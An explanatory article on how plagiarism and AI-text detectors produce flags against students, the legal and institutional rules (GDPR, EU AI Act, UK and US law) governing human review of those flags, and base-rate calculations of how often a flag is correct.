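# Human review of AI-detector and plagiarism flags in academic misconduct cases

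## How a software flag becomes a misconduct finding

Academic misconduct means breaking the rules for assessed work, for example by copying without acknowledgement or handing in text written by another person or an AI tool. Universities and schools use two kinds of software to look for it. Text-matching software, often called a plagiarism detector, finds passages in a student's work that match a database of sources. An AI-text detector estimates from the wording alone whether a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, wrote the text. Either can produce a flag, usually a score or label, that marks the work as suspect.

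Nearly all institutions leave the finding of misconduct to a person, and the companies that sell the software tell them to. Turnitin, which licenses its products to more than 16,000 universities and schools, writes that it "does not make a determination of misconduct" and that the final decision rests with the instructor or other reviewer. GPTZero, which sells an AI-text detector, advises against using a result as the only basis for punishment. This arrangement, in which a person must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect, is called a human in the loop. How well it protects an honest student depends on what the reviewer can find out and do. Plagiarism checkers and AI detectors differ a good deal in how much they allow the reviewer to find out.

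### Text-matching software

Most text matching uses a technique called fingerprinting. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken explain it in *Winnowing* (2003) with a toy text, "A do run run run, a do run run". The program first removes whatever should not affect a match, here the spaces, comma and capitalization, leaving 21 letters. It then takes every sequence of five consecutive letters (adoru, dorun, orunr and so on, 17 in all) and turns each into a number using a fixed formula called a hash. Identical sequences always produce the same number and different ones rarely do, so the program can compare numbers instead of text.

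Storing every number for a very large collection would take too much space, so the program keeps a selection. Schleimer and colleagues slide a window of four numbers along the sequence and keep the smallest number in each window. In the toy text this leaves five of the 17 numbers, which, with their positions, are the document's fingerprints. The choice depends only on what is inside the window, so a copied passage produces the same fingerprints wherever a student puts it. If the program kept every fourth number instead, a student could defeat it by adding one letter at the start, because every later run would move along one place. With runs of *k* characters and windows of *w* numbers, the method is guaranteed to find at least part of any shared passage of *w* + *k* − 1 characters or more, which in the example means eight. In practice the operator sets *k* higher than the length of ordinary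 idioms.

Turnitin does not publish its algorithm, but its article *The detection is in the details* confirms that the company largely uses fingerprinting. Turnitin's *How to bring deeper meaning to the similarity score* explains that the system splits a submission into phrases, drops common words such as "and" and "the", gives each phrase an identifying number and looks for that number in its databases. According to the article, those databases hold about 70 billion live or archived web pages, 180 million academic articles and over 1.2 billion pieces of student work.

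The instructor receives a similarity score and a report. The score is the number of matched words divided by the number of words in the submission. (Turnitin's guide for students reverses this division.) The report highlights each matching phrase and, as the University of Waterloo's *Guidelines for Students on How to Use Turnitin* (2023) explain, links to the source. In Turnitin's report, the instructor can open the full source text or exclude the match.

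High scores often have innocent causes. Correct quotations and references count as matches, and so does a student's own earlier draft if it is already in the university's repository. In an example from Turnitin's student guide, Eric obtains his classmate Jane's paper and submits it first. When Jane submits the original a few days later, her score is 100%. The same guide states that "Turnitin does not check for plagiarism". Low scores can also mislead, because the software cannot match text it cannot access. Teesside University's *Understanding the contents of a Similarity report* mentions password-protected pages and very recent web updates. *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, 2020) tested 15 text-matching systems in eight languages and concluded that software can help a person find similar text but cannot determine whether the similarity is plagiarism.

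### From "is this copied?" to "who wrote this?"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A language model composes new sentences, so an essay it writes will usually not match any source closely enough to raise the similarity score. Instructors who had been checking whether a text was copied now had to determine who wrote it, which a database search does not show.

After GPTZero went viral in January 2023, many other companies launched AI detectors, according to *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023). The paper covered the tools available that winter but left out several because they looked like replicas of an open-source detector for GPT-2, a much older model. Turnitin added its own detector in early 2023 and placed the result inside its similarity report. The two scores are independent, but instructors who had spent years reading one percentage in that report now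 saw a second one beside it with a different meaning.

### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector is a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into groups from labelled examples. Its developers train it on texts by people and texts by language models until it separates the two as well as possible. One difference it can pick up is predictability, since language models tend to choose probable next words more consistently than human writers do. Turnitin explains its detector to customers partly in these terms, but it also says that nobody programmed the current model to measure predictability or any other single feature. The model learned many patterns at once from the training data, so the company acknowledges that individual predictions "may not always be explainable in simple feature-by-feature terms".

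The version of Turnitin's AI detector introduced for English submissions in October 2026 gives every sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. It labels sentences that score above a threshold set by the company as AI and the rest as human. The percentage the instructor sees is the share of evaluated sentences labeled AI. Headings, lists, references and tables do not count, and the system will not process a document with fewer than 300 words of prose. Results from 1% to 19% appear only as an asterisk because Turnitin found more mistakes in that range.

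GPTZero's percentage, by contrast, is the model's confidence in classifying the whole document as AI, Mixed or Human. "100% AI" therefore does not mean that a machine wrote every sentence. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* gives the example of a document that scored 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. It was a human article that ChatGPT had polished, so "mixed" was correct. Other detectors assign three labels by setting two cutoffs on a single score. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses a version of the detector EditLens in which a score below 0.16 means human, a score from 0.16 to 0.63 means edited with AI, and anything higher means AI-generated.

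These differences are easy to miss. UW-Superior's *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, a help page for instructors, says that the higher the Turnitin score, the more likely it is that AI generated or manipulated the submission. Turnitin defines the score as the share of the text that its model labelled as AI. That share and the likelihood of AI use are somewhat related, since Turnitin regards its lowest scores as the least reliable, but a score of 40% does not mean a 40% chance that the student used AI.

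A detector will make two kinds of mistake wherever the developer sets the threshold. A false positive is honest work that the software flags, and a false negative is offending work that it misses. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) shows mathematically that as long as some texts could have come from either a person or a machine, no threshold or better classifier can eliminate both kinds of mistake. Turnitin says it prefers to miss some AI writing in order to keep false positives below 1% of fully human documents, a figure that needs independent testing. This preference also matters for human review because reviewers mostly see work that the software has flagged. They can correct a false positive, but a false negative reaches them only if an instructor becomes suspicious without the software's help.

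### What a reviewer can check

An instructor who doubts a similarity score can open the source and read the two passages side by side. Within minutes she may see that the student copied a paragraph, or that the match is a footnoted quotation. She doesn't need to understand hashing or trust the software, because the source exists independently of it.

An AI score gives the instructor no source to compare with the essay. The University of Kentucky, whose teaching centre recommends against using detectors for assessment, lists as their first limitation that they cannot verify their results outside their own statistical analysis, whereas a similarity checker can point to another document. GPTZero's advanced scan highlights in yellow the sentences that pushed the result towards AI, and Turnitin's report colours the sentences that scored above the threshold. In both cases, the highlighting shows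 the instructor only which parts of the student's essay produced the score.

Even a correct detector score would not settle whether a student committed misconduct. Schnell separates the steps between a flag and a finding: the text resembles machine writing, a machine produced it, this student used the machine, and the use broke the rules. Each step needs evidence or assumptions beyond those for the step before, and in Schnell's view a detector can contribute to the first one or two at most. The last step can be the hardest. A course may forbid students to submit a paragraph that a model generated but allow them to have a model tidy up a paragraph they drafted, and the University of Kentucky's guidance observes that a detector cannot tell these apart.

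The missing evidence has to come from outside the finished text. One source is process evidence, such as drafts, notes, version histories and other records of how a student made the work. Another is a viva, an oral examination in which the student explains and defends the work. Schnell compares the viva to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. An examiner can likewise base each question on the student's last answer, which is impossible with a finished essay. But students can manipulate some records, and an oral performance depends on nerves and verbal fluency as well as on who wrote the essay.

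### One essay from flag to outside review

This invented case shows where people come into the process. It follows a common sequence, though institutions differ in the details and the names they use. Lena, a second-year history student, writes a 2,000-word essay herself over two weeks in an online word processor. Her course allows spelling checks but forbids AI-written text. Turnitin returns a similarity score of 14% (280 matched words) and an AI score of 65% (52 of the 80 sentences it evaluated). Only Lena knows that the AI flag is a false positive.

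Lena's instructor makes the first decision. She opens the matched sources, sees that the 280 words are footnoted quotations and titles in the bibliography, and drops the plagiarism flag. To judge the AI score, she has the highlighted essay, the percentage and her memory of Lena's earlier writing. She may do nothing, talk to Lena or refer the case, and at some universities she may settle a minor case herself with a lower mark. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* asks instructors to treat the score as "a single data point" alongside what they know of the student. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* says it is wrong to assume that high scores automatically lead to allegations. A flag that the instructor sets aside normally goes no further.

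Lena may not have seen the report. Turnitin's FAQ tells instructors that students cannot view it unless someone sends them a copy, while *Using the AI Writing Report* describes a way for instructors to give them access. Either way, the university decides whether she can respond to the details of the accusation.

If the instructor refers the case, it goes to an academic integrity officer, a staff member who screens allegations for a department or the whole university. The officer sees the essay, the AI report and the instructor's letter, and then Lena's reply. He may dismiss the case, ask for more evidence, offer a lighter penalty in return for an admission, or send the case to a panel. This is usually the best time to present process evidence. Lena's word processor has kept two weeks of saved versions, which show paragraphs being expanded, moved and deleted. If she had worked offline and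 overwritten a single file, the officer would have had little beyond the score and her denial.

A misconduct panel decides whether a student broke the rules and sets any penalty. It is usually a small group of academics, sometimes with a student member, though in some places one officer decides alone. The panel reads the file, hears Lena and may question her about the essay. It then applies a standard of proof, which is how sure it must be before finding misconduct. Many universities use "more likely than not", and some require more certainty. The panel may clear her or impose anything from a warning or a mark of zero to suspension or expulsion. It cannot tell from the detector's score whether the case meets the standard, partly because the chance that a flagged essay is machine-written also depends on how many students in the group used AI.

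If the panel finds against her, Lena can appeal within the university. Different staff review the panel's file, its reasons and her grounds of appeal. The rules commonly limit those grounds to a procedural fault, new evidence she could not have produced earlier, or an unreasonable outcome. The appeal body may uphold the decision, reduce the penalty or send the case back for a fresh hearing, but it does not usually decide afresh who wrote the essay. Outside review is narrower still. In England and Wales a student can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, an ombudsman for higher education, and in many countries a student can go to court. These bodies work largely from the university's record and mostly consider whether the university followed its own rules and reached a decision it was entitled to reach. If it did not, they can tell it to reconsider or put matters right.

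Five sets of people may handle Lena's case, but usually only the first three consider who wrote the essay. The officer and the panel also start from a colleague's suspicion, which the score produced. That makes them vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence should cast doubt on it. The University of Kentucky's guidance warns that detector results can look definitive even to users who know the limitations.

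### The four conditions of meaningful review

Every person in this sequence could sign the file without testing the flag, and the university could still truthfully report that a human made the decision. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result, and uses them. These four conditions are the standard for judging the evidence on whether human review works.

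The reviewer needs evidence beyond the score. For a text match, this is the source. For an AI flag, it is process evidence, earlier work that the student wrote under supervision, or the student's answers in a viva. The reviewer also needs details about the detector, such as what its percentage measures and which version produced it. Turnitin warns that its scores may change as the model develops, although an essay keeps its old score until someone submits it again. If a panel resubmits Lena's essay months later, it could therefore get a different score for the same text.

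A competent reviewer must be able to read the score correctly, and the UW-Superior page suggests that even a university's official guidance may not ensure this. The reviewer must also know the kind of writing in question. Turnitin says false positives can include text with little structural variation, repetitive text and paraphrase that develops no new ideas. The University of Kentucky's guidance adds boilerplate, accounts of specific methods and definitions of well-established concepts. Someone who marks laboratory reports every week knows that methods sections are supposed to sound alike, but a panel member from another discipline might take the uniform prose for a sign of AI.

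AI flags take a long time to review because the report does not include the evidence for or against them. If an instructor has 150 essays and ten flags, and each flag takes two hours of correspondence, reading drafts and conversation, she has 20 hours of extra work in the middle of marking. Reviewing the similarity reports for the same ten essays might take her an hour in all.

A reviewer has authority over a flag if they can reject it. An instructor lacks this authority if her university makes her refer every score above a fixed number, and an appeal body lacks it on the question of authorship if it may consider only procedural faults. A panel also lacks it in practice if it treats the flag as correct until the student proves otherwise, because the student cannot prove that the detector was wrong and can only offer evidence about how they worked.

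It is harder to tell whether reviewers use the evidence they have than whether they have it. Written reasons help if they show that someone opened the version history or compared the essay with earlier work. The share of flags that reviewers overturn is a weaker guide. A panel that upholds nine referrals in ten may be accepting the software's flags without checking them, or instructors may have dropped the doubtful cases before the panel met.

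## What laws and university rules require of the human reviewer

Parts of the four conditions for meaningful review already appear in law. European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, the EU's AI Act sets out what a human overseer must be able to do, and US courts require public universities to hear students before disciplining them. Lawmakers and courts developed these rules mostly for other problems, such as credit scoring, exam surveillance and school suspensions, so it is often unclear whether a rule covers a flagged essay.

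### Decisions "based solely" on software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A recital (an explanatory passage that guides interpretation) adds that such decisions should not concern children, which matters for schools.

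Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, so a university doesn't comply just by having someone sign the finding. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. That covers three of the four conditions, but the guidelines don't mention the fourth, time. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion in a case about Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had.

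Article 22 can also apply because of the score itself, rather than because of what the reviewer does. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, is a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) about a woman who could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked to see her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said, much as Turnitin says of itself, that it only informed its clients, who made the actual decisions.

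The court considered whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it had a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone. The calculation was plainly automated, and its effect was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on it and a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Producing the score was therefore an automated decision, even though the bank decided whether to lend. The court reasoned that otherwise the agency could avoid Article 22 by calling its score preparatory, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

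### Whether a detector score could qualify

On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner said that AI systems that prepare decisions are like credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's short news report *Hamburg*. An AI-text detector is such a system, but it is less certain whether its score would meet the three conditions.

The first two are arguable. A university might say that no decision about the student has taken place, because a detector assesses a text whereas a credit agency assesses a person. But the CJEU held in Nowak (2017) that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data. Article 22 also covers automated processing in general, and evaluating personal characteristics is only one example. A score that suggests a student did not write her own essay is at least close to an evaluation of her behaviour.

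The third condition is harder to meet because it depends on what the university does with the score. A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) points out that SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. In Lena's invented case, the instructor, the officer and the panel could each reject the flag. If each of them examined her drafts, the score started the process but did not determine the result. If the instructor referred every essay above 50% and the panel convicted every student who could not disprove the score, the university would be relying on the score much as the bank did.

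A claimant would need to show, from the reasons in individual files, that the panel based its decision mainly on the score. A high conviction rate would not be enough. If 95 of 100 flagged students are found to have broken the rules, but 90 of them admitted it or could not explain their own essays in a viva, the panel may have relied mainly on the admissions and vivas. The claimant might also argue that the referral alone affected her significantly, for example because the university withheld her marks and she missed a deadline for a master's course, though SCHUFA doesn't settle that argument.

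Another difference is that SCHUFA was a controller, meaning an organisation that determines why and how it uses personal data. Universities usually buy detection under contracts that make the university the controller and have the vendor process essays on the university's instructions. If so, the university is responsible for both the score and the finding, and the gap between two organisations that worried the CJEU is smaller. A court might then skip the question of whether the score is a decision and ask, as the Amsterdam court did, whether the university's own reviewers did anything meaningful.

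Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so if it covers the detector score, a university could breach it even if the student never invoked it. The university would need one of the three exceptions, and it could hardly argue that the score is necessary for a contract when many universities decide these cases without detector scores. The student could also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", which would be difficult to provide because Turnitin cannot always explain individual predictions.

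### The AI Act and the take-home essay

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the most detailed description of a human reviewer in any of these texts. Article 14 requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

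This is close to the definition of meaningful review. However, awareness of a bias is a modest aim, because a panel member who knows that people defer to machines can still defer to one. The duties also apply only if a detector is high-risk.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its four education entries cover systems intended for admissions, for evaluating learning outcomes, for assessing the level of education a person should receive, and for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests". The last entry is the most obvious fit for an AI detector, but it may not cover essays written at home. A student who writes an essay over two weeks is not taking a test in the ordinary sense, although the essay may decide her grade.

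The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat plagiarism as prohibited behaviour and a test as something that leads to a grade, but they limit the entry to controlled situations such as supervised written or oral exams. Under the draft, checking homework or essays for plagiarism or improper collaboration falls outside the entry because the student typically works unsupervised, the check comes after submission, and nobody monitors behaviour live. The Commission's web page *Education and vocational training* repeats the example of a plagiarism check, as does *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* (Limante, 2026), a presentation by a legal officer in the Commission's AI Office.

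None of the three documents mentions AI-text detectors. Their shared example is a comparison "against a database of existing content", which is text matching. But their reasons readily apply to AI detectors, because these also examine finished work that a student wrote unsupervised. On the Commission's reading, Article 14 would not protect Lena.

Two arguments support the opposite result. The first relies on the purpose of the education entries. The Commission's page explains that AI systems in education may determine the course of a person's life and affect their ability to earn a living, as an expulsion based on a false flag would. The second relies on the entry for evaluating learning outcomes, since a detector flag can turn a good mark into a zero. This second argument is difficult because the draft guidelines define such evaluation as appraising knowledge, skills and competences against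 a standard, whereas a detector appraises only who or what wrote the text. The first argument is better, but Annex III is an exhaustive list, and a court would have to read "during tests" very broadly to cover an essay written over a fortnight.

Supervised exams are harder to classify. If students type an essay in an exam hall and the university runs the files through a detector the next day, any misconduct took place during a test. The draft says the entry covers monitoring that happens "asynchronously" as well as live, which suggests the detector is high-risk. But it also says the system must be intended for use during a controlled testing situation, and a detector sold for all kinds of coursework may not be.

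According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a human to make the final decision, because human involvement doesn't affect whether the system's purpose falls within Annex III. Human involvement can, however, help to show that a system performs only a minor or preparatory task. In one of the draft's examples, a human proctor notices suspicious behaviour in an online test and then uses AI to confirm or reject the suspicion. The Commission would exempt that system because it improves on a completed human activity. The exemption seems generous, since a person who already suspects a student may be especially ready to accept an AI result that confirms the suspicion.

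These draft guidelines are not binding. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) that the Commission published them on 19 May 2026 without a formal timetable for adoption, and that only the CJEU can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

The duties themselves were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Vendors revise their detectors often, and it is unclear which new versions would count as a significant change. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Public authorities may include public universities, depending on how a court classifies them. The delay also affects students'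 rights, because Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions only if the system is high-risk. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, the classification rules in Article 6 do not apply during the postponement, so the right covers no systems until they do.

One duty in the Act already applies when an instructor reads a detector score. Article 4 concerns staff AI literacy and covers AI systems of every risk level. It originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, a sufficient level of literacy. Under the 2026 amendment, they must take measures to support its development. A university that bought a detector and never taught staff what the percentage means would have trouble meeting even the weaker requirement, but the article does not specify how much training is enough.

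### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if it was reached with "no meaningful human involvement". The word "meaningful" is now in the UK statute, whereas in the EU it comes from guidelines. The Act doesn't define the word, but it requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

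The same section's rule for the intelligence services gives some idea of the meaning. Their processing is entirely automated only if it includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so an opportunity is enough even if no one takes it. Parliament used different words for everyone else, so a university should have to show more than that its panel could have rejected the flag. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London local government technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, rejects token review and calls for reviewers' work to be "timely, meaningful, and competent".

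Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. The new rules allow most significant decisions to be fully automated, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. If Lena's panel merely ratified the score, that alone would not mean a British university had broken the law. The university would still owe her those safeguards, and many universities would say that their appeal process already provides them. But in an appeal limited to procedural faults, nobody would reconsider who wrote the essay.

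### Due process and contract in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from depriving people of liberty or property "without due process of law". This limits how public universities and schools discipline students, because they are part of the state. Private institutions are generally exempt.

The Supreme Court set the minimum procedure for school suspensions in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), after administrators in Columbus, Ohio, suspended high school students for up to ten days without a hearing. The court held that a student facing such a suspension must receive oral or written notice of the charge. If she denies it, the school must explain its evidence and let her tell her side. The justices added that longer suspensions and expulsions may require more formal procedures. Lower courts had already applied similar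 ideas to universities, notably in *Dixon v. Alabama* (1961), a case about Black students expelled from a state college after civil rights protests.

Courts use *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much more procedural protection a serious case needs. In that case, the government had stopped a man's disability benefits before holding a hearing. The court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure and the likely value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

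Under this test, a student facing expulsion over an AI flag has a reasonable argument for further review. Her degree and reputation are at stake. The risk of error depends on how often the detector flags honest work and how many of those errors the panel can catch. A viva or an inspection of version histories would add evidence that the score doesn't provide, and would take perhaps an hour or two of staff time. A warning on a minor assignment would justify much less review. The test has no formula for combining these factors, so two judges can accept the same error rate and still disagree about whether a viva was required.

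*Goss* also seems to require some disclosure. If the only evidence is a score, explaining the evidence should at least mean telling the student about the score and what it is supposed to measure. *Goss* does not clearly entitle her to the full report or to the detector's test results. Neither case requires the decision-maker to understand the software. Due process, as the Supreme Court describes it, mainly requires giving the student a chance to be heard, and a panel can do that and still defer to the score. The court has also required less process for academic judgments, such as dismissing a student for poor clinical work, than for discipline. Cheating is usually a disciplinary matter, but a university may describe a zero for suspicious work as an academic judgment.

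At private universities, students mostly rely on contract law and the institution's published rules. Many state courts treat the student handbook as part of a contract and ask what a student could reasonably expect from it. New York's highest court held in *Tedeschi v. Wagner College* (1980) that a private college must substantially observe its own procedure for suspending or expelling a student. Some courts also ask whether a decision was arbitrary. The wording of the local policy can therefore matter more than any general principle. If the handbook promises that an officer will examine drafts before referring a case, a student can complain that nobody did, but a brief look may be enough if it promises only that "a staff member will review the allegation". Judges have had to apply such provisions in cases about students accused of using AI, and ombudsmen elsewhere can also hold a university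 to its own rules.

### The rule against a score as sole evidence

The most common rule specific to detectors is that an AI score should not be the only basis for action against a student. Turnitin tells its customers this, GPTZero gives similar advice, and many universities have adopted the rule in policies or staff guidance. For British schools, the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main exam boards, says that detection tools should be part of a holistic approach that considers all available information. A vendor's advice does not bind a university by itself, but it can become enforceable if the university writes it into its own regulations.

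The rule is useful because it forbids an instructor to fail Lena solely for her 65% AI score and makes everyone in the sequence look for the evidence that Turnitin's report lacks. But it sets no standard for the quality of that evidence. An instructor might add a second detector's score, which could be wrong for the same reason as the first if both wrongly flag plain, regular prose. She might add that the essay "reads like ChatGPT", an impression she formed after seeing the flag, or that Lena has no drafts, although many honest students overwrite their files. Any of these would give her something besides the score but little information about who wrote the essay.

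The rule also doesn't limit how much weight a panel gives the detector. A panel could rely almost entirely on the detector, cite one unusual phrase as corroboration, and still comply. The SCHUFA test is stricter because it depends on how strongly the decision-maker draws on a score, whatever else is in the file. A better university rule would require at least one piece of evidence that is independent of the detector and that would probably have looked different if the student had written the work herself. Failing to explain the essay's central argument in a viva might qualify, with allowance for nerves, but a missing draft usually would not.

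### Can people do what the rules require?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and identifies three main approaches: restricting decisions based solely on automation, as Article 22 does; emphasising human discretion to override the software, as the vendors' advice does; and requiring human input to be meaningful, as the UK Act does.

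Green argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. Research on algorithmic advice suggests that people often defer to bad recommendations and override good ones, and that neither explanations nor instructions reliably prevent these errors. Green also argues that if the oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives a flawed tool undeserved legitimacy. An agency can buy software it would not trust to decide alone, add a reviewer who cannot correct it, and tell the public that humans remain in control. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting it. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan.

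Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines who gets blamed when such an arrangement fails. A moral crumple zone is a human who absorbs responsibility for a failure in an automated system they had limited control over. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on operators and pilots who had been working with confusing automation. An instructor who accuses an honest student because of a detector could end up in a similar position, since the vendor can say that it never determined misconduct and the university can point to its policy against relying on the score.

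The comparison has limits. A pilot may have seconds to understand what the autopilot is doing, while an instructor has days and can choose not to refer the essay. She has more control than Elish's operators and so deserves more of the responsibility, at least where her workload and her university's rules leave her a real choice. Elish's concept also focuses on how blame moves from the institution to its reviewer, but Lena faces the greatest harm because she may lose her degree.

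The best reply to Green's first objection is that misconduct review can be a different task from the ones he has in mind. Much of the research concerns people who see an algorithm's prediction about a future event, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and must decide on the spot whether to trust it, before anyone can check the outcome. Lena's panel is judging something that has already happened, so it can open her version history or question her about her sources. People may be poor at guessing when a score is wrong but still good at checking facts that the software never had. This reply applies only if the panel investigates, rather than just reading the highlighted report. It also assumes that those records and interviews are informative, which needs separate evidence.

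Another reply is to accept that individual reviewers are unreliable and design the process around them. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assumes that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He borrows remedies from the design of democratic institutions, including collective decisions, duties to give reasons and ways to challenge decisions. Misconduct procedures already contain versions of all three, but they work less well if every stage relies on the same detector score, because the checks are then not independent.

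Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to assess, because nobody knows how many universities would have refused to buy detectors if vendors had not promised that humans would decide. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023, so talk of human judgment has not reassured everyone. A defender of the review requirement can add that without it, universities might keep the software and drop the reviewer. Green would answer that they should first have to justify the software. He seems right on that point, since a university that must review flags should still have to ask whether it has good reason to produce them.

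Legal duties can also lead universities to keep records they otherwise would not. The GDPR's accountability principle requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies, and Uber lost partly because it could not show who its reviewers were or what they knew. A university with the same obligation has a reason to record which evidence a panel examined and why the panel was persuaded.

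A law or policy sets out what a reviewer owes the student and gives the student grounds for complaint, but its text can't show whether the reviewer opened the version history or had time to. Even in SCHUFA, the outcome depended on a finding that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases, which nobody could have learned from reading Article 22. The equivalent facts about universities are in their case files, along with any reasons the panels wrote down.

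## What a detector score can and cannot prove

A panel that gives weight to a detector score assumes that such scores are usually right. Whether they are depends on the software's error rates and the share of students who break the rules, and a short calculation combines the two. Mathematicians have also worked out limits on how good any detector could be.

### What "98% AI" might mean

Schnell imagines an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and reads "98% AI-generated". The figure might be the probability that AI wrote the essay, which is the natural reading, but it might also be the share of sentences that the software labelled as AI, a rank within a reference collection, a measure of similarity to machine text, or a model score that the developer converted to a percentage. Turnitin reports a share of sentences and GPTZero a level of confidence. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026)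 explain in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* that GPTZero applies whichever of its three labels has the highest probability, even if that probability is below 50%.

The share of essays a detector flags also depends on which labels count as a flag. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's program. It flagged 29% of the essays submitted in 2025 when they counted only high-confidence "AI written" results, and 54% when they also counted "mixed" results and lower confidence levels.

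Even a well-calibrated probability depends on the mix of texts the developer used to calibrate it. Suppose half of those texts were machine-written, and so were 98 of every 100 that scored 98%. A score of 98% is 49 times as common among machine-written texts as among human ones. In a class where one essay in ten is machine-written, the odds that a given essay is machine-written are 1 to 9 before anyone sees its score. A score of 98% multiplies those odds by 49, giving 49 to 9, or a probability of 84%. In a class where one essay in 100 is machine-written, the same score gives a probability of 33%.

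The chance of misconduct also depends on what the course allows, so none of these figures measures it directly. The calculations that follow assume a course that bans all machine-written text, so the chance that a text is machine-written is also the chance of misconduct.

### From error rates to the chance that a flag is right

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged essays that really break the rule, depends on three numbers. They are the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* (the share of machine-written essays that the software flags) and the false positive rate *f*. Out of all essays, a share *b* × *d* are machine-written and flagged, while a share (1 − *b*) × *f* are honest and flagged. The positive predictive value is therefore

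*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 essays are machine-written, and a detector catches 80% of those and flags 1% of the honest ones. It correctly flags 800 machine-written essays and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 honest ones. About 90% of the 890 flags are correct, rather than the 99% one might expect from a 1% false positive rate, because the 1% applies to the much larger group of honest essays.

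The result changes quickly with the base rate and the false positive rate. This table keeps the 10,000 essays and the 80% detection rate.

| Base rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 4,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 1% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 5% | 1% | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 10% | 4% | 800 | 360 | 69% |
| 5% | 4% | 400 | 380 | 51% |
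| 1% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |

If 5% of essays are AI-written and the detector wrongly flags 4% of honest essays, about half of its flags are wrong.

If a panel had no other evidence, a flag that is right 90% of the time would meet a "more likely than not" standard but not one that required 95% certainty. A flag that is right 51% of the time would barely meet the lower standard, and one that is right 45% of the time would fail it. The 95% figure is only an illustration, because stricter legal standards such as "clear and convincing" have no official percentage. Whether a flag alone meets a standard also depends on how common cheating is. If a detector catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest work, more than about 1.2% of submissions must involve cheating for a flag to meet "more likely than not", and more than about 19% for it to reach 95% certainty. If the detector wrongly flags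 4% of honest work, those thresholds rise to about 4.8% and 49%.

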